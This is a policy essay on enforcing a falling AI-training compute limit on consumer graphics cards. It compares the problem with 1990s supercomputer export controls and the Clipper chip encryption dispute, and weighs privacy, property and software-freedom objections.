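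Foreign competition was a weak argument for the increases. American companies dominated the market, and none reported losing a tier 3 sale to a foreign rival, according to GAO's *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998). The Commerce Department replied that the availability of foreign machines was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. GAO disagreed, but its finding does not rule out the problem the Stanford study described. A country that can't buy from a foreign manufacturer can still get an American machine from a reseller, as China did with the Sun computer.

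GAO's strongest criticism was that officials raised the limits without finding out what other countries could do with the faster machines. The Energy Department finished a study of the effect on nuclear weapons programs in June 1998, two and a half years after the first big increase. The department concluded that China's program stood to gain the most. In August 2000 the government set the tier 3 limit at 28,000 MTOPS, just above the speed of an eight-processor computer that it expected to be widely available within months. The report justifying the decision mentioned 22 military uses of computers, although researchers had already identified 172 at or below the new limit.

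GAO did not think the old limits would have worked, but it wanted the government to know what it was giving up. A second Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concluded that hardware controls could still work, but much less well than before. The researchers had trouble finding tasks that were extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country, and possible only on computers whose export the government could control.

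The Bush administration also found it easier to raise the limits than to abolish them. In January 2002 it raised the tier 3 limit to 190,000 MTOPS, which allowed exports of a popular type of 32-processor server. But in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the rules Congress had passed in 1997.

### What carries over to a halt

The Stanford framework applies easily to AI. The floor is the amount of training people can do on hardware that inspectors cannot monitor, and the most important task is training a dangerous model. A training limit can work only while that task needs more compute than the floor, and the gap between them narrows as hardware and methods improve.

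In 1995 the gap between the floor and the first group of military tasks was small. Those tasks needed less than twice the speed of the floor, and the researchers expected the floor to pass that speed within about two years. If gaming computers were the only concern, MIRI's proposed halt would begin with a wider gap, since one RTX 5090 would take about 380 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But MIRI also doubts that inspectors could reliably monitor clusters of sixteen H100s, which could perform that many in two years, so the floor as Stanford defined it would be close to the limit from the start.

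When computers too widely available to control became powerful enough for a military task in the 1990s, officials raised the export limit and accepted that more countries could do that task. The United States could tolerate a rival having better weather forecasts, for example. A halt on AI training would need a different response because its purpose is to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. Officials could not allow that task and restrict only the others.

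The tier 3 limit for civilians rose about twelvefold between January 1996 and January 2001, or roughly 1.65× a year. When officials were slow to raise export limits, the limits were too strict and companies lost sales, whereas a slow decision under a halt would leave the limit too high. Congress required six months' notice before the government could raise the computer speed at which exporters had to notify it of a tier 3 sale. If each cut in a training limit also took six months, the limit would be 1.7 times too high by the end of that time with methods improving 3× a year, and 3.2 times too high at 10×.

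A limit on speed may also be less effective against AI training than it was against some military uses. A computer that tracks incoming missiles has to produce an answer within seconds, and Goodman's team often used deadlines like this to work out the minimum speed for a task. But a person training a model in secret can use a slower computer and wait longer for the result.

A halt would have other advantages over the 1990s export controls. American companies could sell fast computers freely at home and in most allied countries, so a buyer in China needed only one dishonest dealer in a country with looser rules. A worldwide agreement would cover those countries as well. Governments would also track AI chips from the factory, whereas export officials usually learned about a computer only when someone wanted to ship it. Colin Powell, defending looser controls in January 2001, argued that "if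 we don't sell them, somebody else will." That argument is much weaker if every country with chip factories has accepted the same rules.

Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that "uncontrollable" depends on what cost people will tolerate, which in turn depends on how dangerous they think a lost computer would be. Their floor reflected what government and industry would spend to slow down foreign weapons programs. Governments that believed a single illegal training run could kill everyone might spend far more and also restrict production, so the experience of the 1990s does not prove that they could not control gaming cards.

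But controls on chip production would not cover the cards that people already own. These cards are small, easy to resell and far more numerous than the few thousand machines that 1990s manufacturers thought they could track.

Tracking those cards would not be enough either. After 1997 the Commerce Department had to inspect computers above a set speed that had been exported to tier 3 countries, and by January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 inspections. Inspections could confirm that a computer was where it was supposed to be, but not what its owner was doing with it. GAO also looked at proposals to attach electronic tags that would report back to the United States. Officials at the nuclear weapons laboratories and the Energy Department warned that tagging would need the owner's cooperation, that an owner left alone with a tag could tamper with it, and that even a working tag could not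 identify the program a computer was running.

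## What enforcement on personal computers would involve

Governments could enforce a falling compute limit on personal computers in many ways, from ending production of fast graphics cards to searching homes. The least intrusive measures apply to factories and shops, so they miss the cards people already own. Officials would need the owners' cooperation, access to internet traffic or entry to their homes to reach those cards.

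Most of the technical tools were designed for data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates each of 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development (R&D), or speculative. The table lists each measure with the rating of the mechanism closest to it. The ratings are probably too optimistic for homes, where the owner has the machine to themselves.

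| Measure | Who acts | What officials can observe | Cards already sold | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End production | Chip factories and designers | Factory output | Not covered | Deployable now or near-term |
| Cap speed or memory | Chip designers | Product specifications | Not covered | Not rated |
| Register sales | Manufacturers, shops and buyers | Who owns each card | Only if owners register them | Near-term |
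| Check location | Chip designers and server operators | Roughly where a card is | Mostly not covered | Near-term in software, R&D for secure hardware |
| Report workloads | Chip designers and owners | What a card is computing | Only if owners cooperate | R&D for counters on the chip |
| Inspect internet traffic | Internet providers | Size and timing of transfers | Covered while online | Not rated |
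| Buy back or search | Police and inspectors | The machines themselves | Covered if officials find them | Inspection deployable now |

### Factories, data centers and homes

Fewer than 20 factories make the chips that matter for AI, according to Scher and Thiergart. The chips are also fairly easy to trace after they leave the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch could link to the company that owned them.

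Gaming cards are far more scattered. Manufacturers shipped 11.2 million graphics cards for PCs in the third quarter of 2026, more than half the number of frontier AI chips in the world (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). They shipped about 12 million in the second quarter, up 10% on the first (Peddie, 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). Together these figures imply about 34 million cards in nine months. Most are much slower than an RTX 5090, but a falling limit would reach many of them later.

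Hardware also gets harder to find as the amount enforcers need to look for shrinks. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container and uses about as much power as an ordinary mid-sized business. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden hardware is the first part of enforcement to fail, and that it gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The analysis doesn't cover consumer cards such as the RTX 5090, which uses less power at full load than a kettle.

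The same paper is more optimistic about new chips, because officials can follow each one from the factory to a monitored site. If they do this reliably, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. But this depends on officials knowing from the start which chips to track. Under a falling limit, each cut would cover slower cards that people had already bought legally and without any record. If methods improve 3× a year, the limit would reach an RTX 5090 in 5.4 years, and at the 2026 rate of sales, manufacturers would ship roughly 240 million more cards by then. To avoid leaving those cards untracked, officials would have to start tracking cards years before the limit reached them.

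### Ending production

Governments could order chip designers and factories to stop making consumer chips above a certain speed. Scher and colleagues propose halting AI chip production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor, and the same power could extend to gaming chips. Inspectors would check what the factories made and would not need to know who owned a graphics card. Ansari thinks monitoring of chip factories could be deployed now and comprehensive production controls in the near term. Satellite images and electricity records can help confirm that a factory has closed.

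A production ban would be expensive for people who use graphics cards for games, video editing or scientific work. They could keep their old cards, but replacements would become scarce. A milder shortage is already under way. *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) attributes pressure on the gaming market to AI companies' demand for memory. A ban would cut supply much further, and it would have to cover slower chips as the limit fell.

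One way to soften the ban would be to keep making the chips but install them only in data centers, where people could use them over the internet. Barnett recommends this approach for AI chips, with fewer direct sales to small buyers and more cloud access. Scher and colleagues suggest moving some small clusters into data centers, where their owners could keep using them remotely, and do not consider this very onerous. Remote access would be a bigger change for gamers, who would need a fast connection and depend on a company's servers to play.

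Controls on chip factories also become less effective as the limit falls. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. Slower chips can be made in less advanced factories, which are easier to build and hide.

### Capping speed or memory

Designers could instead sell cards that are too slow or have too little memory for the prohibited training. Officials would need only the cards' specifications and a way to test samples, and only a few companies would have to cooperate. Customs officers could stop imports that broke the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites Indonesia's enforcement against smartphones that did not meet its requirements as a precedent.

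Nvidia's cards for China show that such products can sell, but slowing only the AI functions would gain a few months to a little over a year. A stricter cap could restrict what software a card runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests encouraging companies to make most consumer AI chips more like game consoles, which make it hard to run arbitrary programs. Governments could do this with a small tax on general-purpose chips or on fast networking. People who only play games might hardly notice, but programmers, students and researchers would pay more or lose the ability to run their own software.

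Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that can run models but cannot practically train them. These would take at least two years to develop and test, and longer to produce in large numbers. Some existing chips lack operations that training needs, but skilled users might still find ways to train on them. Scher and Thiergart think it may be extremely difficult to make a chip of this kind that stays secure as training methods improve.

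Barnett's option of a memory cap applies to a whole unmonitored cluster rather than to each card. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why the draft agreement now limits the memory of such clusters as well as their speed. In a simulation of secret training spread over many sites, the memory cap nearly doubled the cost of a frontier-scale run and required five times as many sites, which means more staff and more opportunities for discovery.

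The cap equals the memory of 40 RTX 5090s, so it would have to fall a long way to affect an ordinary gaming computer. Lower caps would also stop people from running larger models that were still legal. People can modify cards after buying them, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, cites news reports of Chinese workshops reconditioning gaming cards for AI work.

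### Registering sales

A register would record each card's serial number and owner, so officials could see when someone was accumulating cards, but not what the cards were being used for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a global register in which chip factories would report how many chips they made and where they sent them. Ansari classes a chip register as a near-term measure, mainly because so few factories make advanced chips.

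The draft agreement asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, and Scher and colleagues explain that they mean sales above one H100-equivalent. An RTX 5090 counts as about 0.42 H100-equivalents by its export-control score, so a sale of two would fall below that level and a sale of three would exceed it. Scher and colleagues considered formally tracking every such chip and sale, but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain after governments have catalogued the clusters. That expectation is reasonable for H100s, but tens of millions of gaming cards would remain.

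Aarne and Petrie suggest a lighter check, in which officials ask distributors for proof that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. This could expose bulk buying without a record of every owner. But once a single card was enough for prohibited training, even a buyer who looked like an ordinary consumer could be a concern.

A full register would also have to track second-hand sales. For AI chips, the draft requires 14 days' notice of a transfer, approval before it goes ahead, and supervised destruction of broken chips. If those rules applied to gaming cards, someone selling an old card to a friend would have to give two weeks' notice and get approval first. Cards sold before the register began would appear only if their owners reported them or if shops had kept usable records.

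### Checking location

Some researchers want to verify where AI chips are by timing their replies to messages. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond of the server's message being sent cannot be more than about 150 kilometers away. Measurements from several servers can narrow down the location further.

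Ansari classes the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The system also depends on keeping the key secret from the chip's owner, and Ansari says hardware secure enough for this still requires R&D. The proposals build on security features in data-center chips such as the H100. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, supporters of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on securing exported chips, say it targets data-center chips rather than gaming cards.

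Location checks suit export controls, which depend on what country a chip is in. They would be much less useful for enforcing a training limit, because timing alone cannot reliably distinguish a home from a nearby warehouse, and a card used for illegal training might never leave the address where its owner registered it.

Barnett recommends that new AI chips work only while they can prove their location. If gaming cards had to do the same, people could not play offline, and a server failure could disable their computers. Someone would also hold a continuous record of roughly where each card was. The system would not cover most older cards, because an owner could decline to install an update and the card might lack the necessary security hardware.

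### Reporting what a card runs

Workload reporting comes closest to measuring what a training limit restricts. A counter on the chip could add up its operations, or software could try to recognize training from the way the chip behaves. H100s already have counters, but they were designed for finding faults and would do little to stop an owner from altering the readings. Ansari therefore puts secure counters in the R&D category. The same paper cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would then take another four years to become widespread.

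On that timetable, a program that began on the first day of a halt would take five and a half to eight years. By then the training limit would have reached an RTX 5090 if methods improved 3× a year or faster. Development would have to start well before the halt for the counters to be ready in time, and older cards would still lack them.

A counter could also enforce the limit directly. In one design Ansari describes, each chip uses up an allowance as it computes and stops working properly when the allowance runs out. Suppose a gaming card's yearly allowance equaled the training limit. When the limit reached one card-year, someone who played for three hours a day would use at most an eighth of the allowance. If officials then cut the allowance threefold each year, that person could run out after less than two years of cuts. With tenfold yearly cuts, this could happen within eleven months.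 To avoid this, the counter would have to distinguish games from training.

Software can already recognize training fairly well under favorable conditions. Ansari cites classifiers that were 95% accurate across ten types of model, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. Those classifiers ran in data centers whose operators cooperated, and nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate deception. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note that current graphics chips provide little trustworthy information about their own activity. They explore measurements of timing and memory use that might help when neither the computer nor its graphics card can be trusted.

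A sensor outside the chip does not rely on the chip's own reports. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a sensor measured the electric current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours. A program that had learned the pattern of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the measured periods of prohibited training, even when the training was disguised. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

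That is a strong result for a data center, where an inspector could look into each alarm. At the same rate, a million home computers running for two hours a day would produce about 227,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and further work might lower the rate. But the permitted work in the test consisted of idling and running AI models, whereas home computers also run thousands of games and other programs. Someone would also have to install a sensor in every machine and make sure it stayed there.

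Even if officials could detect every training run, detection alone would not show that a person had broken the law, because small runs would still be legal. Officials would need to add up the operations in each run, possibly over many months and several machines. The records needed for this could reveal a great deal about what people did with their computers.

Data centers can protect monitoring equipment with guards, cameras and regular inspections, but at home the owner has unsupervised access to it. Ansari warns that security features tested for data centers may not be effective elsewhere, and Aarne and Petrie think most of their own mechanisms for preventing malicious use are poorly suited to consumer chips.

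### Inspecting internet traffic

Internet providers could help detect people who train a model together on many computers. The computers have to exchange data during training, and Barnett suggests that providers look for suspicious patterns in those transfers. Providers could see how much data moved, when, and between which addresses, even if the data were encrypted. Unlike measures that rely on new hardware, this monitoring would cover old computers from the start.

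Ansari's taxonomy does not include this kind of mechanism, so it gives no readiness rating for it. Barnett warns that competent adversaries might defeat the checks and suggests intelligence agencies as an alternative. Training methods that need less communication also make the task harder. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Providers would have to distinguish this traffic from backups, video uploads and other large transfers, and mistakes could lead to investigations of innocent customers.

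Large groups might still be easier to find by other means. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably discover an attempt to pool many consumer cards. A person training on one computer does not need to exchange data with other computers during the run, so traffic inspection would be most useful before the limit reached a single card, when prohibited training still required many of them.

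### Buybacks and searches

To remove existing cards, governments could offer to buy them, require people to hand them over, or search for them. Scher and colleagues note that the US government can take private property for public purposes if it pays fair compensation. At an assumed average of $1,000 each, buying only the cards shipped in the first nine months of 2026 would cost about $34 billion. Owners would also lose machines they used for work or leisure, and they could not use the compensation to replace them if new cards were no longer on sale.

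A voluntary program would be least effective with the people who mattered most, since anyone planning illegal training would have a reason to keep their cards. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument about AI chips, that the danger depends on the number left unmonitored rather than their share of the total. Collecting 99% of those 34 million cards would leave 340,000. Aarne and Petrie think recalling existing consumer cards would probably be impractical, and that restricting new sales would do little to stop malicious users who could get older cards.

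Compulsory searches would require far more inspectors than existing arms-control agreements do. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, and countries have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. If each of the 34 million cards were in a different home and an inspector visited five homes a day, 250 days a year, one round of visits would take about 27,000 inspectors a year. Manufacturers would ship another 45 million cards in that year if sales continued at the same rate.

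Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but the rating is for inspecting data centers, chip factories and storage sites. Even there, inspection is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. In a home, an inspector could confirm that a computer was not training a model during the visit, but the owner could start a run after the inspector left. Preventing that would mean removing the card or leaving monitoring in place.

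## The encryption disputes of the 1990s and what they show

In the 1990s the US government tried to ensure that police and intelligence agencies could decrypt people's calls and messages. It promoted an encryption chip that let officials decrypt calls and restricted exports of strong encryption. Hardly anyone bought the chip, and by 2000 the government had lifted most export limits on commercial encryption software.

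A halt that reached personal computers would also restrict what people do with general-purpose machines they own. Graphics cards are easier to control than encryption programs because only a few factories can make their chips. But methods that reduce the compute needed for training can spread as easily as encryption programs did.

### Encryption on home computers

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the twentieth century, almost no one but governments and armies had strong encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that uses two linked keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with a person's public key, but only that person's private key will decrypt it, so strangers can communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret.

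In 1991 the computer scientist Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let people encrypt files and email on their own computers. The same year, Senator Joe Biden added language to an anti-terrorism bill saying that communications companies should make sure the government could read messages when the law allowed it. The proposal did not advance, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history that openly sides with opponents of encryption controls. By 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the US government, was discussing a permanent answer to the spread of encryption.

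Americans could legally use any encryption they liked within the United States, but they needed an arms license from the State Department to export it. This applied even to someone who only put a free program on the internet.

### How the Clipper chip worked

The problem became urgent in 1992, when AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on ordinary telephone lines. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative that police could wiretap, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it by promising to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original version, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) by Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time.

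The White House announced the new chip, called Clipper, on April 16, 1993. It relied on key escrow, which means that someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. A call and a wiretap would work like this:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key in two and gave one part to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury Department, so that neither could decrypt a call alone.
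2. When a call began, the two devices agreed on a temporary key. The chips used it to encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a cipher (encryption method) designed by the NSA.
3. Each chip also sent a Law Enforcement Access Field of 128 bits. It contained the serial number (32 bits), the temporary key in encrypted form (80 bits) and a checksum for detecting errors or tampering (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole field with another key that all Clipper chips shared.
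4. The receiving chip checked the field and refused to decrypt the call if the field seemed invalid.
5. Police with legal authority for a wiretap recorded the call and used the shared key to open the field. They gave the serial number to the two agencies, combined the two parts of the permanent key, and used it to recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

The government could offer the public a strong cipher in Skipjack because police did not need to break it. A panel of outside experts estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to what it cost in 1993 to break DES, the existing standard cipher. But Skipjack's design was classified, so other researchers could not check it, and companies could get the cipher only inside tamper-resistant chips made under a government license.

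Clipper was voluntary. The government hoped its own purchases would make the chip a standard, and it let companies export Clipper products freely.

### Why hardly anyone used it

When NIST asked for public comments on the plan in 1993, only two of the 320 replies were positive. Many critics did not trust the government to hold the keys, and some expected it to ban other kinds of encryption later. Manufacturers disliked having to buy an expensive chip from a single supplier when software could increasingly do the same job. Twenty-six large computer companies, including Apple and IBM, criticized the plan on economic grounds, and more than 50,000 people signed an electronic petition against it.

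The government still adopted Clipper's technology as a federal standard in February 1994. In March, a CNN/TIME poll found that 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

Blaze then discovered that users could encrypt with Clipper while sending an access field that was useless to the police. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design goal and was the only one that combined strong security with lawful wiretaps.

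The Clipper plan was already in trouble when Blaze discovered the chip's flaw, which Kehl and colleagues call the final blow. Most of the opposition came earlier, and AT&T was the only company that ever made a full Clipper product. Officials kept promoting key escrow in software for several years after the discovery.

A more basic objection was that criminals could use other encryption. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal or terrorist group would use the one code to which the government held the keys. The Clinton administration answered that terrorists would need Clipper to talk to banks, suppliers and other outsiders. This would be true only if most people adopted the chip. By 1996 Clipper was defunct, and the Justice Department had been the only significant buyer of phones that used it.

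Congress did pass a narrower law in 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. It required telephone companies to make lawful wiretaps possible on their networks, but it did not require them to decrypt what customers had encrypted themselves. The government found it easier to impose requirements on a limited number of companies than to get a monitoring device into equipment that people owned.

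### Export limits on key length

Officials also limited the length of the keys in exported products. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. A computer that tried a million keys a second would need about 13 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key.

| Year | What companies could export |
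|---|---|
| 1992 | Certain 40-bit ciphers, after a quick review |
| 1996 | 56-bit encryption, if the company promised to add a way to recover keys by the end of 1998 |
| 1999 | 56-bit encryption without that promise |
| 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after a review |

The limits weakened encryption inside the United States too. Netscape made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. The stronger version was so inconvenient to get that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the weaker one.

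As computers got faster, a key of any fixed length became easier to break. In the late 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that broke DES, which uses 56-bit keys. Officials wanted exported encryption to be weak enough for the NSA to break, but thieves could eventually break it too. This made low limits on key length harder to justify, especially once people were sending credit card numbers over the internet.

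Commercial demand and foreign competition probably did most to end the limits. By the mid-1990s, foreign encryption products were already widely available, and experts were predicting that American companies would lose billions of dollars. The loss estimates are less certain, since they were forecasts that suited the industry's case. Foreign competition was a stronger argument for encryption than it had been for fast computers, because a foreign company could write an encryption program without a chip factory.

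Opponents also challenged the rules in court. In *Bernstein v. United States* and similar cases, they argued that source code, the text of a computer program, is a form of speech, so requiring a license to publish it violates freedom of speech. The lawsuits added to the pressure, but the biggest changes came from the White House. President Clinton moved most commercial encryption off the list of controlled weapons by executive order in 1996, and in September 1999 the White House announced the end of nearly all limits on retail encryption products. The 2000 rules also made an exception for publicly available source code.

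The controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years, but people who cared most about secrecy could use PGP. Ordinary users are unlikely to train a dangerous model, so a halt would mainly need to stop the few people determined to do it, and they would look for a way around the rules.

### What carries over to a compute limit

Clipper resembles some of the proposals for monitoring AI chips. A graphics card that proved its location or reported its operations would also need a secret key, tamper-resistant hardware, and checks its owner could not bypass. Clipper's task was much simpler than telling a training run from a video game, yet Blaze found a way around its access field within about a year of the launch. This suggests that governments should let outside researchers attack a monitoring system for years before relying on it in millions of homes, though one hurried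 design does not prove that every such system would fail.

Clipper's poor sales are weaker evidence. Customers could refuse to buy the chip, whereas a halt could require chip designers to build monitoring into every new card. Governments could not have enforced a similar rule for encryption programs, because anyone with a computer could write or copy one.

The best reason to expect a compute limit to work better than the encryption controls did is that each additional RTX 5090 has to come from a factory, whereas people could copy PGP a million times at almost no cost. A worldwide halt would also leave no foreign supplier to replace the missing cards.

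Controlling the factories would not help with cards already sold or with new training methods. People can copy those methods and open model weights as they copied PGP, though the largest weight files take longer to download.

MIRI's proposed research restrictions therefore resemble the encryption controls more closely than limits on chips do. The free-speech argument from *Bernstein* would probably apply to those restrictions too, since they could stop researchers from publishing code. A rule against owning a fast graphics card raises different questions, about property and privacy.

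Commercial pressure against the limit could be smaller or greater than the pressure against encryption controls in the 1990s. It could be smaller because few people need to train large models at home, whereas online shops needed strong encryption, and a rule that didn't affect games might not bother most owners. It could be greater because a limit low enough to require monitoring or confiscating graphics cards would affect everyone who used one for games or work. Companies that wanted more capable AI would also have reason to oppose the halt from the beginning.

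Officials in the 1990s worried about losing wiretaps and foreign intelligence. Advocates of a halt believe far more is at stake, and people who agree with them might accept controls they would have rejected as a way to catch criminals. But the officials also warned of terrorism, and most of the public still opposed Clipper.

Higher stakes also make partial success less useful. If half of all criminals had used Clipper, police could have listened to half of their encrypted calls, which would still have been useful. But stopping half of all illegal training runs would not be enough if a single one could be catastrophic. Leahy's objection that the most dangerous people would avoid the system is therefore more serious for a halt than it was for Clipper.

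### The NSA's request in 2026

In late 2026 the US government again tried to limit work on cryptography, the study of secure communication. This time it was concerned with AI systems that find weaknesses in encryption, and it went directly to the companies that built them.

On December 3, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

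Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

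The statement did not announce a pause, and reports differ on whether all the companies agreed to one. VandeHei wrote on December 6 that this was unclear. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

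The same sources said the NSA was considering longer-term rules that might require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and might let the agency see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. It said a clearance requirement would be the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

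OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the same work, and told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supported careful disclosure of dangerous findings but opposed slowing the research, since other countries could make the same discoveries. Shafi Goldwasser is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The joint statement cited this argument about other countries, even though Reuters' sources said both companies had paused.

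A national pause can quickly use up a lead over other countries. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and Chinese laboratories kept working on the same problems, the pause used up almost two-thirds of the lead. A worldwide halt would avoid this if other countries complied, but governments would have to verify that nobody was continuing in secret.

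The NSA could make its request privately because only a few companies were known to have models that could do this work. It did not have to monitor anyone's home computer. If open models reached the same level, asking a few companies to stop would no longer be enough.

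## Civil-liberties objections and replies

Monitoring home computers would affect far more people than asking a few AI companies to stop their research, and it would raise objections about people's rights. MIRI's researchers share some of these objections. Scher and colleagues call monitoring consumer computers "certainly not morally desirable," and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement says the agreement's limits are meant to exclude most household and personal use. The objections therefore apply to what a falling limit could eventually require, not to anything MIRI has proposed for homes.

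Most of the objections have a good answer while the limit is high, because almost nobody could exceed it with a home computer. The answers get weaker as the limit falls. Montana has made it harder for state and local officials to restrict computing, but its law would not stop a federal ban.

### Privacy in the home

A home computer can hold its owner's letters, photographs, medical records and bank details. Police normally need a reason to suspect someone of a crime before they search one. To find a few people training illegal models, officials would have to check everyone else's computers too. They would also have to keep checking, because a training run can last for months.

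The draft agreement's precedents for this kind of monitoring come from workplaces. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site. The owners of those businesses chose to enter a regulated industry, but someone who buys a computer to play games has not, and monitoring would also affect anyone else who used the machine.

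Some of the draft's safeguards would be hard to keep when enforcement reaches people's homes. International inspectors need credible information and the agreement of every Executive Council member before they visit a suspected site. They can make at most 20 such visits per country each year, so national police would have to do almost all the work. The draft also encourages whistleblowing, which in a data center would usually come from employees. At home, the people most likely to know about illegal training are relatives, housemates and friends.

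Supporters of monitoring can reply that it need not reveal much, since a chip could report only that its total stayed under the limit. A June 2026 project on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog investigates whether trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, could help verify AI work while keeping data private. For data centers, the draft already requires officials to log their access to training data and forbids inspectors from removing storage devices.

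This reply is strongest for a counter that adds up every operation regardless of program. A system that had to distinguish training from games would raise false alarms, and people whose games triggered one might have to show an official what they had been running.

Supporters can also argue that the danger justifies the intrusion. If one person with a gaming computer could cause a catastrophe, officials would have to act before they had grounds for suspicion. Suppose one in a million buyers of the 34 million graphics cards shipped in the first nine months of 2026 wanted to train a dangerous model. That would be 34 people, and a system that caught 90% of them would miss about three.

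The same arithmetic counts against monitoring, because only a nearly complete system would provide much protection. The argument also assumes that home training is that dangerous. A low limit would not prove that it is, since officials might set the limit well below their best guess of how much compute a dangerous model needs.

### Property in one's own machine

Under a falling limit, a graphics card could become illegal even though neither the card nor the owner's use of it had changed. A buyer could not know how long the card would stay legal, because the draft agreement has no timetable for lowering its limits.

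People who kept their cards could still lose some control over them. A monitoring system has to resist tampering, so owners might be unable to install their own low-level software or replace certain parts. Several US states have been moving in the opposite direction. Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) lists eight that have passed laws meant to make it easier and cheaper for people to repair their own technology. But as the title indicates, the laws are not being enforced, so they have not yet given owners much protection.

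Governments already restrict ownership of some dangerous things and can compensate people whose property they take. The draft also lets owners keep legal title to chips they move into a monitored facility.

Fair compensation would be difficult to calculate under a falling limit. If people expected officials to ban a card in a year, its market price would drop well before the ban. Compensation at that price would leave owners with much less than the card had been worth to them. If governments had stopped production first, old cards might instead become scarce and expensive. Refunding the original purchase price would avoid both problems.

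### Freedom to write and run programs

An ordinary computer can run almost any program its owner chooses. Designers cannot easily remove its ability to train AI models without affecting other programs, so blocking only training would require a supervisor, meaning software or circuitry that checks what the owner wants to run and can block it. The supervisor would have to be one the owner could not remove, and whoever controlled it could later use it to block other programs, such as encrypted messaging apps.

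Supporters of a supervisor can answer that many people already accept something similar. Apple approves most of the programs that run on iPhones, and console makers approve games. But these are companies' decisions, and a customer who dislikes them can buy an ordinary PC. A law that covered every fast graphics card would take away that alternative.

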